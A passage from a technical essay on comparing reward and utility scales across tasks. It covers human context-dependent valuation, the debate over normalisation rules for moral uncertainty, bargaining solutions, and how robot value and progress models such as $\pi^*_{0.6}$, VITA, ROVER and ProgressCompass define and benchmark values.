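People fall somewhere in between. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023) analyses data from 75 participants. Some contexts offered rewards of 1 or 0, and others 0 or −1. Participants chose the better option 73 per cent of the time on average during learning and 65 per cent overall in the test phase, so they must have known something about how the contexts compared.

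Participants did worse than chance when choosing between the best option from a losing context and the worst from a winning one, picking the winning option only 40 per cent of the time. The losing option lost 1 point in 10 or 20 per cent of cases, for an average of −0.1 or −0.2, and the winning option won 1 point equally often, for an average of 0.1 or 0.2. For the 10 per cent options, range adaptation would rescale the losing option's average from −0.1 to 0.9 and leave the winning option's at 0.1. With complete adaptation, participants should therefore have chosen wrongly far more than 60 per cent of the time, and with no adaptation, less than half the time.

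Researchers have tried to find out which form of normalisation people use. Divisive normalisation divides an option's value by the sum of the values in its context. If two options are worth 50 and 10, the better one gets 50/60, or 0.83. Adding a third option worth 30 reduces this to 50/90, or 0.56. With range normalisation, the best option gets 1 in both cases. To distinguish between the two, Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, varied both the number of options and the range of their values. The results supported range normalisation over divisive normalisation.

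Why people would normalise rewards is less clear. Brochard and Daunizeau (2024), in *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts*, assume that neurons can only fire within a limited range. They show in artificial neural networks that reducing the resulting loss of information leads to range adaptation. BRC has a similar constraint, since its network can only represent values between −10 and 10.

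Other researchers doubt that people rescale rewards at all. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* proposes that people also reward themselves for reaching a goal, such as getting the best outcome on offer. Not losing would then feel like a success when every other outcome is a loss. In a model built on this idea, the weight on the internal reward averaged 0.46, and participants with a higher weight made more of the mistakes described above. But a model with range adaptation also fitted the choices adequately, so these data can't establish which explanation is correct.

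*Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* points to a simpler influence, a tendency to repeat earlier actions. During learning, participants choose the best option in each context more often than the others. If they prefer options they have chosen often, they will favour the best option in a poor context over the worst option in a rich one, even if they have not learned relative values.

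Whatever the explanation, these choices are mistakes because a euro is worth the same in both contexts. A person who remembered the two ranges could convert the relative values back into money and choose correctly. PopArt stores μ and σ, so it can always recover the original values, but the original values for tasks A and B have no common unit.

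## Is there a correct exchange rate between two utility scales?

Any normalisation that puts tasks on a common scale also sets an exchange rate between them, even if the engineer only wanted stable training. Economists and philosophers have long looked for an exchange rate between utility scales, and some argue that one normalisation is fairer than the others.

### Comparing people and comparing moral theories

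Economists face this problem when they compare utility between people. A person's choices fix their utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, so each person's unit is arbitrary. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord give the example of Alice, choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, choosing between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's choice matters twice as much to her as Bob's does to him. Yet people often make such judgements, and anyone adding up welfare across a population needs them.

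Philosophers have the same problem with a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. A popular proposal is to score each option by its expected *choice-worthiness*, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it:

$$\text{score} = p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + \dots$$

Here $u_1$ is the option's choice-worthiness according to the first theory, and $p_1$ is the person's *credence* in that theory, or how likely they think it is to be true. Suppose a policy would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. Adopting it is wrong under average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, but rejecting it is wrong under total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. Calculating the score requires knowing which wrong is worse, and neither theory includes that comparison.

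The same question arises for two reward functions as for two people or two theories. The rules that follow also need a set of options that both functions can score. Two separate corridors share no states, but both functions can score a plan for a robot that serves both corridors.

### Three rules and one choice

Suppose a hospital robot has four possible plans. Plans a and c deliver the post, by different sides of the corridor. Plan b delivers medicine, and plan d delivers nothing. One utility function, $u$, gives 1 for post, and another, $v$, gives 1 for medicine:

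$$u = (1, 0, 1, 0) \qquad v = (0, 1, 0, 0)$$

The manager has a credence of 0.52 in $u$ and 0.48 in $v$, and has to choose between a and b. She divides each function by a measure of its size before adding them. *Range normalisation* divides by the gap between the best and worst options. *Variance normalisation* divides by the standard deviation over the options, which makes the variances equal. *Mean-max normalisation* divides by the gap between the average option and the best one. The four plans count equally in the average and the standard deviation.

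| Rule | Size of $u$ | Size of $v$ | One unit of $v$ counts as | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 unit of $u$ | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 0.433 | 1.15 units of $u$ | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| Mean-max | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 units of $u$ | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Plan b is better if one unit of $v$ counts as more than 0.52/0.48, or about 1.08, units of $u$. Only variance normalisation gives a higher rate than that.

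Each rule has a reason behind it. Economists know range normalisation as the zero-one rule. The philosopher Ted Lockhart defended a version of it as a matter of equity among moral theories, arguing that the best available action should count as equally right under every theory, and the worst as equally wrong. Andrew Sepielli replied that one could just as well equalise the mean and the maximum. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, finds this mean-max rule the most appealing. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he describes an agent's job as improving the outcome from what a random policy would achieve to the best possible. Variance normalisation uses the whole distribution, so no single option sets the scale.

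In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong interprets most of these rules in terms of how much utility you would give up to take control from someone else. For range normalisation, that person is an enemy who always does what is worst for you, and for mean-max it is someone who acts at random. Variance doesn't fit this interpretation because it depends on squared utilities. The amount you would give up is measured in your own utility, so the interpretation explains what each rule holds equal but doesn't provide a common unit.

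### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by a principle of *equal say*, which holds that if somebody finds two theories equally likely, the theories should have equal influence on that person's decisions. They begin with cases where the older rules seem to violate this principle.

Mean-max treats a theory and its mirror image differently. Suppose there are 100 options, and one theory assigns 0 to a single disaster and 1 to the other 99. Its mean is 0.99, which is 0.01 below its maximum, so the rule multiplies the theory by 100 to make the gap 1. A second theory assigns 1 to a single triumph and 0 to the other 99. Its gap is already 0.99, so the rule hardly changes it. A reward function for avoiding one disaster would therefore get 99 times the weight of one for achieving one triumph.

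Range normalisation has trouble with theories that put almost everything into two categories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and the rest in a form of utilitarianism whose outcomes range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Giving both theories the same range makes one lie as bad under the ban as moving from the best of those outcomes to the worst is under utilitarianism, so on this method Sophie shouldn't lie. The verdict would be the same if her credence in the ban were 0.000001 per cent. Variance normalisation reduces this effect, because a theory with half its options at each extreme has a large variance for its range. A reward function that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure has this distribution if about half of all policies succeed.

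They then give two formal arguments. The first starts from the fact that a utility function with the same number for every option can't affect any choice. They measure a theory's say by how far its utility function is from the nearest flat one. For $u$, that is 0.5 everywhere, and for $v$ it is 0.25 everywhere. The straight-line distances are

$$\sqrt{4 \times 0.5^2} = 1 \qquad \sqrt{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2} \approx 0.87$$

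This distance is always proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. Other measures of distance can give different results. Adding up the absolute differences gives 2 for $u$ and 1 for $v$, so a unit of $v$ would count twice as much as a unit of $u$, and b would win easily. Taking only the largest difference gives 0.5 for both, which is the same as range normalisation, so a wins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues like the straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously correct.

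Their other argument comes from voting theory, which measures a voter's power by the chance that their vote decides an election. Suppose we know nothing about how a person divides their credence among theories, and we add a tiny amount to one theory. The chance that this tips the decision between two options is proportional to the difference in their choice-worthiness under that theory. If it does, the gain according to that theory equals the same difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the difference squared, and the sum of the squared differences over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance.

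In the hospital, the two plans in a pair have different values under $u$ in four of the six possible pairs, and under $v$ in three. If one unit of $v$ counts as $x$ units of $u$, equal say requires $3x^2 = 4$, so $x$ is 1.15, as in the table. If only the chance of tipping the decision mattered, and not the size of the gain, the equation would be $3x = 4$ and $x$ would be 1.33. This other rule equalises the average difference between two options. The proof also assumes that complete ignorance means treating all options alike, and that whether one option is available doesn't depend on which others are.

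Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that variance is the best statistical rule because it is the only one that both arguments support. That conclusion seems to me too strong to apply to reward functions.

 Both arguments take the list of options and their weights as given, and with reward functions somebody has to choose them.

### What counts as an option

Plans a and c differ only in which side of the corridor the robot uses, and both utility functions score them identically. If the manager removes c as a duplicate, $u$ becomes (1, 0, 0) and $v$ becomes (0, 1, 0). Their standard deviations are now equal, so variance normalisation gives a rate of 1 and selects a instead of b. Armstrong calls such duplicates clones. Of the five rules he compares, only range normalisation is unaffected by them.

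Irrelevant information can have the same effect. Suppose a robot is equally likely to find itself in task A or task B, and a policy specifies its actions in each. A lamp is then added to corridor A that shows red or green at random. The robot can act differently under each colour, so there are now more policies. If every policy is equally likely, the results under red and green partly average out, which halves the variance of A's contribution to the return. Variance normalisation then gives task A about 41 per cent more weight, although the lamp has no bearing on either task. The lamp doesn't change the weights under range or mean-max normalisation. Armstrong considers variance normalisation's sensitivity to irrelevant information a big worry, since the world is full of details that don't matter to any utility function.

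Range normalisation has a different weakness because it depends on extremes that may never occur. Suppose the list gains a plan e, in which the robot loses the post, with a score of −0.2 under $u$ and 0 under $v$. The range of $u$ grows to 1.2, a's score falls to 0.43, and b wins with 0.48. Nobody would choose e, but adding it reverses the decision between a and b. Armstrong notes that no rule avoids this kind of dependence entirely, unless it lets one utility function dictate the result or sometimes chooses an option that is worse than another under every utility function.

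The manager could try to avoid the problem by normalising only over the options she is choosing between. If those are just a and b, every rule gives the two functions equal gaps, and a wins because $u$ has the higher credence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that this approach can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a person has credence 0.4 in a theory that ranks C above B above A, 0.3 in one that ranks A above C above B, and 0.3 in one that ranks B above A above C. In a choice between two options, the winner is the one favoured by theories with more total credence. B therefore beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by the same margin, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. The approach also treats every decision as equally important under every theory, so a white lie would matter as much to a utilitarian as to a follower of Kant.

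They therefore normalise over all the decisions a person might face, weighting each by how likely the person thought it was before seeing any evidence. They reject using current beliefs as weights, because the exchange rate would then change as the person learned, and someone might choose an option knowing they would later regret it. PopArt uses the kind of weights they reject, since it divides by the spread of the agent's recent returns. Fixed weights avoid the changing exchange rate, but it is hard to say what a robot believed before it had seen anything.

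The rules also differ in how much work they take. Range normalisation requires finding the best and worst policies under each reward function, which may mean solving both tasks first. Variance can be estimated from a sample of policies, which is why a commenter on Armstrong's post recommends it.

### Exaggeration

If people know how their utility functions will be combined, they may misreport them. Suppose the hospital is choosing between a post round, a mixed round and a medicine round. The post department's true utilities are 1, 0.8 and 0, and the pharmacy's are 0, 0.7 and 1. With the same credences as before, the mixed round wins under range normalisation, scoring 0.75 to the post round's 0.52 and the medicine round's 0.48. If the post department instead reports a utility of 0 for the mixed round, that round's score falls to 0.34 and the post round wins.

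Under variance normalisation, the same lie backfires because it increases the spread of the department's reported utilities, which reduces their weight. The medicine round then wins by 1.15 to 1.10. But a smaller lie still works. If the department reports 0.3 for the mixed round, the post round wins with 1.24, against 1.17 for the mixed round and 1.15 for medicine.

Armstrong reports that Cotton-Barratt found variance normalisation resistant to lying in certain circumstances where the liar doesn't know the other utilities. Armstrong adds that lying can sometimes benefit the liar under all of these rules. Such lying matters for reward functions when different teams write them and compete for the same robot, and much less when one designer writes both.

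### When more really is at stake

The aim of giving theories equal influence may itself be wrong, because theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If one theory implies that a decision matters enormously and another implies that it hardly matters, rescaling them to have equal influence misrepresents at least one of them.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the objection seriously and disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant to how theories really compare. They distinguish three aims a normalisation could have: to describe the true exchange rate, to depart from it deliberately (for instance, to stop one person with extremely strong preferences from deciding everything for everyone), or to provide a workable rate where no true one exists. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, covers "variance voting" and comparisons between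 theories in separate chapters.

Their main reason for departing from a true rate is that a theory with huge stakes can determine what someone should do even if they think it is almost certainly false. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.0001 per cent in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives, and the rest of their credence is in utilitarianism. If both theories value a life equally, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

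For reward functions, the objection is strongest when the designer chose reward sizes to show how much each task matters, because giving the tasks equal influence then discards a true exchange rate. Equal influence is a reasonable default for tasks that nobody has ranked.

### Comparing by content

One can also compare two utility functions by finding something that both assign value to, rather than by comparing their shapes. Jennifer Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* surveys proposals of this kind. Jacob Ross looks for a pair of outcomes that the two theories don't disagree about and uses the difference in value between them as the common unit. Christian Tarsney looks for a shared source of value, such as pleasure, and scales the theories so that it contributes the same amount in each.

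Which of two theories dominates depends on where their scales are set to agree, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show with average and total utilitarianism. If the two agree about worlds with a single inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines the answer to almost every real question about population, because the real world has billions of people. If they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism determines almost every answer.

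The same thing happens with two reward functions that share more than one event. Suppose task A gives 1 for a delivery and −0.1 for hitting a wall, while task B gives 50 for a delivery and −1 for hitting a wall. If a delivery is equally good in both, 50 units of B equal one unit of A. If hitting a wall is equally bad in both, 10 units of B equal one unit of A, and a delivery in B is worth five deliveries in A. Whoever makes the comparison has to know which event the designers meant to be equally important in both tasks, and can't tell this from the numbers. Sometimes the two scales share no event, as in Carr's example of a theory that values only happiness and one that values only virtue.

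A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests using a gain in some resource as the common event, so that one extra dollar is worth the same under every theory. For robots, the resource might be a minute of battery life. This works badly for a theory that gives dollars no value, though a broad basket of resources would help. A worse problem, which the commenter also found, is that many things become more valuable per dollar as spending on them falls. When spending falls on something a theory values, setting the value of a dollar equal across theories reduces that theory's weight, which reduces the spending further, until nothing is spent on it.

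### Reading the rate off choices

Riedener (2020) starts from a ranking of options in light of a person's uncertainty between theories and derives the exchange rate from it, rather than using an exchange rate to produce the ranking. Suppose the ranking and each theory satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the ranking also satisfies a Pareto condition, which requires it to follow the theories where they agree. Riedener proves that the ranking then has an essentially unique representation as expected utility, which also determines how the theories' utilities compare. On his constructivist view, these comparisons are the outcome of ideal deliberation about what to do under uncertainty, not independent facts that the deliberation discovers.

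To apply this to reward functions, a designer would have to choose between gambles that involve both tasks. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed delivery in task A and a 20 per cent chance of one in task B, a delivery in B is worth five in A. If the reward for a delivery is 1 in A and 50 in B, the exchange rate is 10 units of B to one of A. This is a practical way to elicit a rate from someone who already has preferences between such gambles, but it is less useful to someone who hoped the rate would tell her which gamble to choose.

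In earlier work, Carr tried to avoid comparisons between theories by doing without theories. Instead, a person has credences directly in hypotheses about how choice-worthy each option really is, with the options' values defined relative to each other. In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, Aboodi (2022) argues that the comparisons still need a justification, because the problem is not specific to theories.

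The difficulty can return when the manager is uncertain about the exchange rate. Suppose she thinks a medicine delivery is equally likely to be worth two or ten times as much as a post delivery. If she sets post at 1, medicine is worth 6 on average. If she sets medicine at 1, post is worth either 0.5 or 0.1, which averages 0.3, so medicine is only about 3.3 times as valuable. Given a choice between a certain post delivery and a 25 per cent chance of a medicine delivery, she should take the gamble if she uses the first scale and the certain delivery if she uses the second. She still needs a reason to fix the value of one delivery rather than the other.

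Carr's more recent paper considers theories that don't determine precise numbers, and represents each with a set of utility functions instead of one. Under one rule she discusses, an option is permissible if it is best according to at least one function in the set. The same idea could apply to an uncertain exchange rate. If the manager can only say that one unit of $v$ counts as between 0.67 and 1.15 units of $u$, then a and b are both permissible, because the break-even rate of 1.08 lies in that interval. If she could narrow the interval to between 0.67 and 1, only a would be permissible, so she wouldn't need an exact rate.

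### Bargaining without a common unit

Nick Bostrom and others have compared a person's moral theories to delegates in a parliament, who reach decisions by bargaining and voting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2023) examine this idea in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Some bargaining solutions give the same answer whatever units each party's utility is measured in, so they don't need an exchange rate as an input.

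The best known is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get if the talks failed. If the robot makes many trips and a fraction $q$ of them deliver post, the gains over delivering nothing are $q$ for $u$ and $1-q$ for $v$. With the credences as exponents, the solution maximises

$$q^{0.52}\,(1-q)^{0.48}$$

The maximum is at $q = 0.52$, so 52 per cent of trips deliver post. Multiplying $v$ by 100 multiplies the whole expression by a constant, so it does not move the maximum. Armstrong classes this as a collective normalisation because the outcome also maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities, with weights that depend on both functions together.

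Scale-free rules can still select different outcomes. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose two parties with equal weight can choose plans worth (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.9, 0.6) to them, or any mixture of these. The Nash solution is (0.9, 0.6), since 0.9 × 0.6 is the largest product available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution mixes that plan with (0, 1) so that each party gets about 0.69. Choosing between the two rules again requires an argument about fairness.

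Both solutions also need a fallback, which is what the robot does if the parties don't agree. If the fallback is plan c, $u$ is already at its maximum and any medicine delivery would lower it, so the pharmacy gets nothing. For two reward functions, somebody has to choose the fallback, and a sensible choice might be a robot that stays parked.

Bargaining also works best when there is something to divide, such as trips, time or the chances in a lottery. If the robot can make only one trip and the manager won't use a lottery, choosing a gives $v$ no gain and choosing b gives $u$ none. The Nash product is zero either way, so bargaining doesn't select one over the other. Even when it does determine how to share the robot's trips, it doesn't show whether the starting state in task B is worth more than the one in task A.

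## Can values be given one meaning that holds in every task?

Exchange rates and bargaining rules are meant for reward functions already written in unrelated units. A designer who still controls the rewards can instead choose them so that value measures the same quantity in every task, such as the probability of success. With these *shared value semantics*, the unit of value is no longer arbitrary.

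### Three quantities a value can refer to

A state's value is a probability of success if the designer gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and sets γ to 1 so that later rewards aren't discounted. Every attempt then has a return of 1 or 0, so the expected return is the probability that an attempt succeeds.

If the designer gives a reward of −1 for every step until success, again with γ at 1, the value is minus the expected number of remaining steps.

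The fraction of the task completed usually isn't a value in the strict sense, because a value predicts future rewards and this fraction describes what has already happened. If the reward at each step equals the gain in progress, the value is the progress still to come, which falls from 1 to 0 as the robot advances. The closest match comes from giving a reward of −1/T per step in a task that always takes T steps, which makes the value equal to the completed fraction minus 1.

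The table applies all three definitions to the corridor. The robot starts three steps from the goal and walks straight there.

| What the number refers to | Rewards, with γ = 1 | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1 for arriving | 1 | 1 |
| Steps left | −1 per step | −3 | −3 |
| Fraction completed | −1/3 per step, then add 1 to the value | 0 | 0 |

The old values of 0.81 and 40.5 no longer apply because the designer has replaced the rewards. The two corridors are now reward-linked, since the same event gives the same reward in both.

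The new rewards can change what the robot should do. A robot that stands still for one step and then walks is just as likely to arrive, so under the first definition standing still has an advantage of zero and the robot has no reason to hurry. Under the second definition, standing still has an advantage of −1 in both tasks, which means one lost step.

A discounted value depends on both whether the agent succeeds and how quickly. With γ at 0.9 and a reward of 1, the starting state is worth 0.81. A robot with a 10 per cent chance of breaking down between steps would have the same probability of arriving. Task A's original values could therefore already be read as probabilities, which have a meaning outside the task's own code, while task B's were fifty times a probability.

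Counting steps only works if failure carries a large penalty. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and dropping a parcel ends the task with no extra penalty. A robot ten steps from the goal would get −10 for finishing the delivery but only −1 for dropping the parcel on its next step, so it would do better to drop it.

### One reward for laundry, coffee and boxes

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, add a penalty for failure and use the same reward for every task. Their model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$, comes from the company Physical Intelligence and turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of two robot arms. It folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles cardboard boxes. After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded, and the rewards are

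$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{on the last step, after a success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{on the last step, after a failure}\\ -1 & \text{on every other step}\end{cases}$$

A separate network learns the values from recordings, without discounting. Its target is minus the number of steps that remained for each moment in a successful attempt, and a large negative number for each moment in a failed one.

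The penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ has to be large enough that failing is never better than continuing, but its size also affects what a value means. Suppose the penalty is 100. A robot that always succeeds in 13 steps has a value of −13. A robot that finishes in three steps but fails one time in ten has a value of −3 − 0.1 × 100, which is also −13. This penalty makes each percentage point of failure risk count as much as one extra step. The network predicts a probability for each of 201 possible returns, which could distinguish these two robots, but the method then averages over those returns.

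Amin and colleagues then rescale the values by dividing each task's values by its maximum episode length, because their tasks differ greatly in length. The rescaled values lie between −1 and 0. A state three steps from completion has a value of −0.3 in a task of at most 10 steps and −0.01 in one of at most 300. The penalty for standing still for a step is 0.1 in the shorter task and about 0.003 in the longer one. A controller that compared these values would rate the robot in the longer task as much better placed, although both robots need three more steps.

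The difference could be large for the robot's real tasks too. The time limit for a successful attempt is 200 seconds for folding a T-shirt, 500 for a button-up shirt and 600 for a box. If these limits were also the maximum episode lengths, a state with one minute of work left would have a value of −0.3 for the T-shirt, −0.12 for the button-up shirt and −0.1 for the box.

Anyone who knows the maximum lengths can undo the division and recover numbers in steps, a unit that the tasks share. With PopArt, there is no such shared unit to recover.

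The rescaling does no harm in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, because the robot only compares actions within one task. Training marks an action as good if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for that task:

$$I_t = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad A(o_t,a_t,\ell) > \epsilon_\ell$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes, $a_t$ is its action and $\ell$ is the instruction. The policy learns from both good and bad actions, with a text label marking which are good, and the robot later acts with the label set to "positive". Adding practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour for espresso and for mixed laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. This is good evidence that the values can rank actions within a task, but the experiments did not test whether they can be compared across tasks, for example whether a half-folded shirt is closer to success than a half-made coffee.

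### Progress read from video

Success labels and step counts require somebody to record how each attempt ended. Many researchers instead want a model that can estimate task progress from any robot video. The usual training label is time. *VITA* (Ziakas and Russo, 2025) labels frame $t$ of a $T$-frame expert video as $t/T$, so progress rises evenly from about 0 to 1.

A progress label based on elapsed time depends on where the recording starts and how fast the expert works. Three frames before the end, progress is 0.7 in a 10-frame video and 0.99 in a 300-frame video. Adding 1 to the rescaled values of $\pi^*_{0.6}$ gives the same numbers. If an expert spends the first 80 seconds of a 100-second recording threading a cable, the label is 80 per cent once the cable is through, regardless of what work remains.

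VITA starts from CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a common form, and adds a small module that changes as the video plays. After each frame, the module is updated with one self-supervised learning step, which needs no labels, so its parameters depend on the earlier frames. This helps distinguish scenes that look alike, such as folding a shirt and unfolding it.

Ziakas and Russo trained VITA on 2,986 demonstrations by one type of robot in toy kitchens and tested it on other tasks, rooms and robots. They scored it by *value-order correlation* (VOC), the rank correlation between its estimates and the order of the frames. A VOC of 1 means the estimates always rise. VITA reached 0.782 on tasks like those in training and between 0.490 and 0.820 when the task, room or robot differed. A recurrent network, which carries its memory in a more conventional way, scored higher than VITA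 on four of the ten test sets.

VITA's estimates also served as a single progress measure for rewarding robots in ten simulated tasks, none of which VITA was trained on. Robots that learned from these rewards scored 0.815 on average, compared with 0.779 for robots that learned from the simulator's hand-written rewards. The confidence intervals overlap, so the two kinds of reward may be equally good.

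In *ROVER*, Schroeder, Biza and colleagues (2025) use progress because they find ordinary value functions hard to define across such different tasks. ROVER asks a vision-language model to split a task into subtasks as it watches. The model sees at most three frames at a time and scores progress on each subtask from 0 to 100. ROVER then divides these scores by the number of subtasks, so each subtask counts equally.

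The result depends on how the model divides the task. Suppose a robot has to pick up a parcel and carry it three steps. Once it holds the parcel, it is 50 per cent done if picking up and carrying are the two subtasks, but 25 per cent done if each step of the walk is its own subtask. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that unnecessary or invalid subtasks can cause errors in ROVER's reasoning about the task's progress.

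ROVER was tested on 543 videos of 27 simulated kitchen tasks, made by adding random mistakes to expert demonstrations. The true progress was computed from distances, such as those from the gripper to the object and from the object to its destination. On videos of nearly expert behaviour, ROVER did about as well as two methods that give the model many more frames. On videos with more mistakes, those methods often reported events that hadn't happened, and ROVER followed the true progress more closely.

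The true progress in this test is itself relative, because the formula sets the largest distance recorded within each subtask to 0 and the smallest to 1. As written, it would assign a 1 to the robot's closest position even if the robot never reached the target. The main score is again a correlation, this time an ordinary one, so multiplying every estimate by 50 or adding a constant to them all doesn't change it.

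### What rank correlation leaves out

Rank correlation has the same blind spot, and a larger one. It replaces each list of numbers by their order, so any set of rising estimates gets a perfect score. Suppose a model produces these estimates for two tasks:

| Moment | Estimate in one task | Estimate in another |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter done | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Half done | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Three quarters done | 0.03 | 0.99 |

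The VOC is 1 in both tasks, although the model's estimate for the second task reaches 90 per cent before its estimate for the first reaches 4 per cent. The VOC is calculated separately for each video, so estimates from the two tasks are never compared. Using elapsed time as the estimate would also give a VOC of 1 on every video.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares models whose outputs differ in meaning and scale, so it uses rank correlation, which doesn't require calibrated magnitudes. The benchmark has 2,792 test recordings of 35 tasks, 15 in simulation and 20 with real robots. It also adds two tests that are hard to pass together by tracking only elapsed time. One plays a successful video forwards and then backwards, so good estimates should rise and then fall. Estimates that only track elapsed time score 1 forwards and −1 backwards, which average to 0. The other test uses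 long tasks in which similar scenes recur, so a model needs to remember what the robot has already done.

The table shows scores, multiplied by 100, for four of the models. None of the four had an example of the task to learn from. GPT-6.1 Sol is a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and the other three are methods designed to evaluate robots.

| Model | Forward video | Forward and backward | Recurring scenes |
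|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward-32B | 93.59 | 25.32 | 90.72 |
| RoboMeter-4B | 86.05 | 89.43 | 2.36 |
| Flora | 94.17 | 83.36 | 90.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.51 | 96.23 | 89.82 |

TOPReward's values mostly track elapsed time. This helps it do well on recurring scenes, because time keeps passing even when a scene repeats, and Liu and colleagues note this as a weakness of that test. RoboMeter assesses the current scene well but misjudges how far the task has progressed when a scene recurs.

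Another test keeps the video and changes the instruction. If a value measures progress on the requested task, it should be higher for the correct instruction than for one that names a different object, action, place or constraint. Flora gave the correct instruction a higher value than all four alternatives in 69.5 per cent of cases. The newer 8B version of Robo-Dopamine, which is also given one demonstration, did so in only 1.2 per cent, although it ranked successful attempts above failed ones 86 per cent of the time. It may be comparing the video with the demonstration and making little use of the instruction.

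Several of the benchmark's other measures do use the sizes of changes in value, but only relative to other changes in the same task. One of them covers tasks in which a robot can do the same subtasks in different orders. If $G$ is the typical gain in value from a subtask and $D$ the typical deviation from that gain when the order changes, the score is

$$\frac{G-D}{G+D}$$

GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest score, 67 out of 100, which corresponds to deviations of about a fifth of the gain. VLAC-8B scores −84 without a demonstration, and its deviations are many times larger than the gains. But multiplying all the values in a task by 50 leaves the score unchanged, because $G$ and $D$ are both multiplied by 50. The test for telling success from failure also only compares attempts at the same task, so a model could rate a finished shirt at 0.3 and a failed espresso at 0.8 without lowering its score.

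### Measuring the size of the error

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressCompass*, do measure magnitudes. They collected 120 recordings of 24 tasks in which the current picture isn't enough to judge progress, and marked where each of 552 steps begins and ends. If a task has $K$ steps and the robot is working on step $a$, of which it has completed a fraction $p_{\text{step}}$, its true progress is

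$$p = \frac{(a-1)+p_{\text{step}}}{K}$$

The reported metrics include rank correlation and average error on a scale from 0 to 100. For five existing models, the average error was between 15.6 and 31.0 points.

In one of their examples, a robot presses the same button eight times. The picture looks the same after every press, and the model gives nearly the same value each time, while the true progress rises by 12.5 points per press. A model given only the current picture can't avoid this, because it must give the same answer after two presses, when progress is 25, as after six, when it is 75. That answer must be wrong by at least 25 points on average. Amin and colleagues treat the current observation as if it contained everything relevant, which they admit isn't true in general, so the values of $\pi^*_{0.6}$ may have the same problem in repetitive tasks.

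Seeing the whole video didn't solve the problem for the existing models. It helped much more when Zhang and colleagues told them which step was under way. If they also supplied the true progress at the start of that step, the errors fell by 77 to 82 per cent. The results for one model, ProgressLM, show how little rank correlation reveals about size:

| What ProgressLM receives | Average error, in points | Rank correlation |
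|---|---|---|
| The instruction for the whole task | 17.95 | 0.74 |
| The current step and the true progress at its start | 4.18 | 0.99 |
| The current step, continuing from its own last estimate | 16.70 | 0.99 |

The estimates in the last two rows are ordered almost perfectly, but the error is four times as large in one row as in the other.

The proposed method, ProgressCompass, uses one vision-language model to identify the current step and another to check whether the robot has finished it. RoboMeter then estimates progress only within that step. This reduced RoboMeter's error from 25.4 to 9.3 points and raised its rank correlation from 0.53 to 0.93, without retraining. On videos cut short so that the robot had done less than the instruction asked, RoboMeter was off by 32.7 points and ProgressCompass by 7.3.

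An average error of 9.3 points over 24 tasks suggests that an estimate of 50 means roughly the same thing in most of them. But that meaning depends partly on a convention, because the formula gives every step an equal share of the progress. If an annotator divided the same recording into more steps, the true progress would change, and so would the error.

### Progress relative to what is left

Measuring an action against the remaining work avoids one of the problems with $t/T$. Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Motus2*, give a segment of a successful recording the target

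$$\frac{\Delta t}{T-t}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of the segment and $T-t$ is the time left when it starts. With three steps to go, one step forward gets 1/3, whether the task began 10 steps from the goal or 300. With two steps to go it gets 1/2, and the last step gets 1. So the target doesn't depend on where the task started, but the same movement counts for more near the end. Segments of failed attempts get the same number with a minus sign, so they are worst just before the recording stops, even if the decisive mistake came early.

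Motus2 controls robotic hands. It proposes several possible movements, predicts a video of what each would lead to, and estimates the value of each outcome. It can pick the movement with the highest value, or it can use the values to train its policy. For training, it converts the value $V_i$ of each candidate into a weight:

$$\hat r_i = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{V_i-\text{mean}(V)}{\text{std}(V)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

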